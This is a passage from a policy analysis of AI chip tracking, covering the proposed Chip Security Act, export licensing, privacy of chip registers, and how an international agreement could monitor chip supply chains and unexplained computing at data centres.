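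The industry disagrees about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia is a member, but its representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Still, Nvidia had little reason to exaggerate, since it would later have to keep such a promise.

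The cost is less clear. The Senate's version would require a study of costs and vulnerabilities within a year, but the study would cover only additional measures, such as protection against tampering (PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*). The basic location requirement would take effect after 180 days, before the study was due.

Supporters argue that tracking would help allies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) suggests that it could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. Without tracking, buyers can face licence requirements instead. Under the November rule, BIS now requires licences for many sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since that rule. Buyers in those countries might well prefer a location check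 to a licence application.

However, they might not want the US government to have a list of their data centres. Timed signals can be less intrusive than an audit, because they may reveal only a chip's general location, while an audit lets inspectors into the building. A register that also names end users would expose much more, including a chip designer's customers and how much each one buys.

Confidentiality rules offer only partial protection. Mast published licence records that were also confidential and contained this kind of information about Nvidia's and AMD's customers. The public learned something important from them, but an allied government or a cloud company could reasonably ask who would be able to release the contents of a register. One answer would be to leave the detailed records with the companies and let officials look up a serial number when they have grounds for suspicion.

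### What an international agreement would have to monitor

Export controls apply to chips that leave the United States or its partners, but an agreement to limit AI development would have to cover every country's chips, including those that never cross a border. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also prohibit keeping chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s together outside a monitored facility.

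The production stages that the proposal's monitors would start with differ in how specific they are to AI.

| Stage | Who performs it | How specific it is to AI |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Three large makers | High: most goes into AI accelerators |
| Logic dies | Mostly TSMC | Low: phones and PCs use the same processes |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Fairly high |
| Testing and server assembly | Many companies on several continents | High: inspectors can identify finished products |
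| EUV machines | Made only by ASML | Low: they also make phone chips and memory |

No single stage of the supply chain is enough to track where AI chips go. HBM deliveries show how many accelerators could be built, but not who receives them. Recipients can be identified at server assembly, but this happens at so many sites that inspectors could miss some. Comparing the two would be more useful than using either alone, because HBM that never turned up in a registered accelerator would need an explanation.

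According to the proposal, tracking raw materials may not be specific enough to AI. The gallium and helium figures support this concern. Neither separates AI from other uses, so a country could double its output of accelerators without a visible change in either.

China's own production is a bigger problem. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four, and monitors could not determine the correct figure from Taiwan or South Korea. They would need access to Chinese fabs and memory plants, just as China would want access to plants that supply American companies.

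Chips already sold are harder still to track, because factory records cannot show where they are today. An initial search that found 99 per cent of the roughly 40 million H100e probably sold by September 2026 would miss 400,000. The proposal would combine mandatory reports from owners with inspections, power-consumption data, whistleblowers and intelligence. Starting a factory register early would leave fewer unregistered chips to find, since another year of growth at the recent rate would add about 66 million H100e.

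Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, and developers are getting better at splitting a training run between many sites that may each look harmless. Inspections could begin immediately if governments agreed to them, but most of the technical methods need years of development.

Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is doing. For that, Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which a data centre records its chips' work and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. The operations left unexplained are at most

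*n* × *o* × *h*

where *n* is the number of chips, *o* the operations each can perform in an hour and *h* the average number of unverified hours per chip. If the result is below the agreed limit, the site cannot have broken it alone. Several sites could still have done so together, so inspectors would have to add up their unexplained operations.

### How quickly each use needs the data

| Use | What the data must show | Time available |
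|---|---|---|
| Licence decision | The buyer's identity, supply and waiting orders | Weeks |
| Enforcement case | Each transfer of particular chips, and who knew of it | Years, if the records survive |
| Treaty breach | Missing chips or unexplained computing | Days to weeks |

Officials can wait for good data before approving a licence, because the chips cannot leave without one. But the data may be out of date by the time the chips ship. BIS approved licences from December 2025, but deliveries remained minimal until July 2026, and American customers' needs could have changed in the meantime. A supply certificate would be more useful if the exporter had to renew it before each shipment.

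Prosecutors need accuracy more than speed, because they have to connect particular chips to particular people. A serial number with a documented chain of owners is much better evidence than a gap in trade statistics. American rules require exporters to keep records for five years, which gives investigators time. But stopping a shipment before it leaves would require a warning within days from a seller, a customs officer or a whistleblower.

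Treaty monitors would have the least time. The proposal would allow at most 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum 8-bit speed, these would need about two and a half years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At that speed, a thousand hidden H100s could do it in 15 days, and 10,000 in about 35 hours. Monthly inspections would come too late in either case, so monitors would have to notice missing chips before anyone assembled them into a working cluster.
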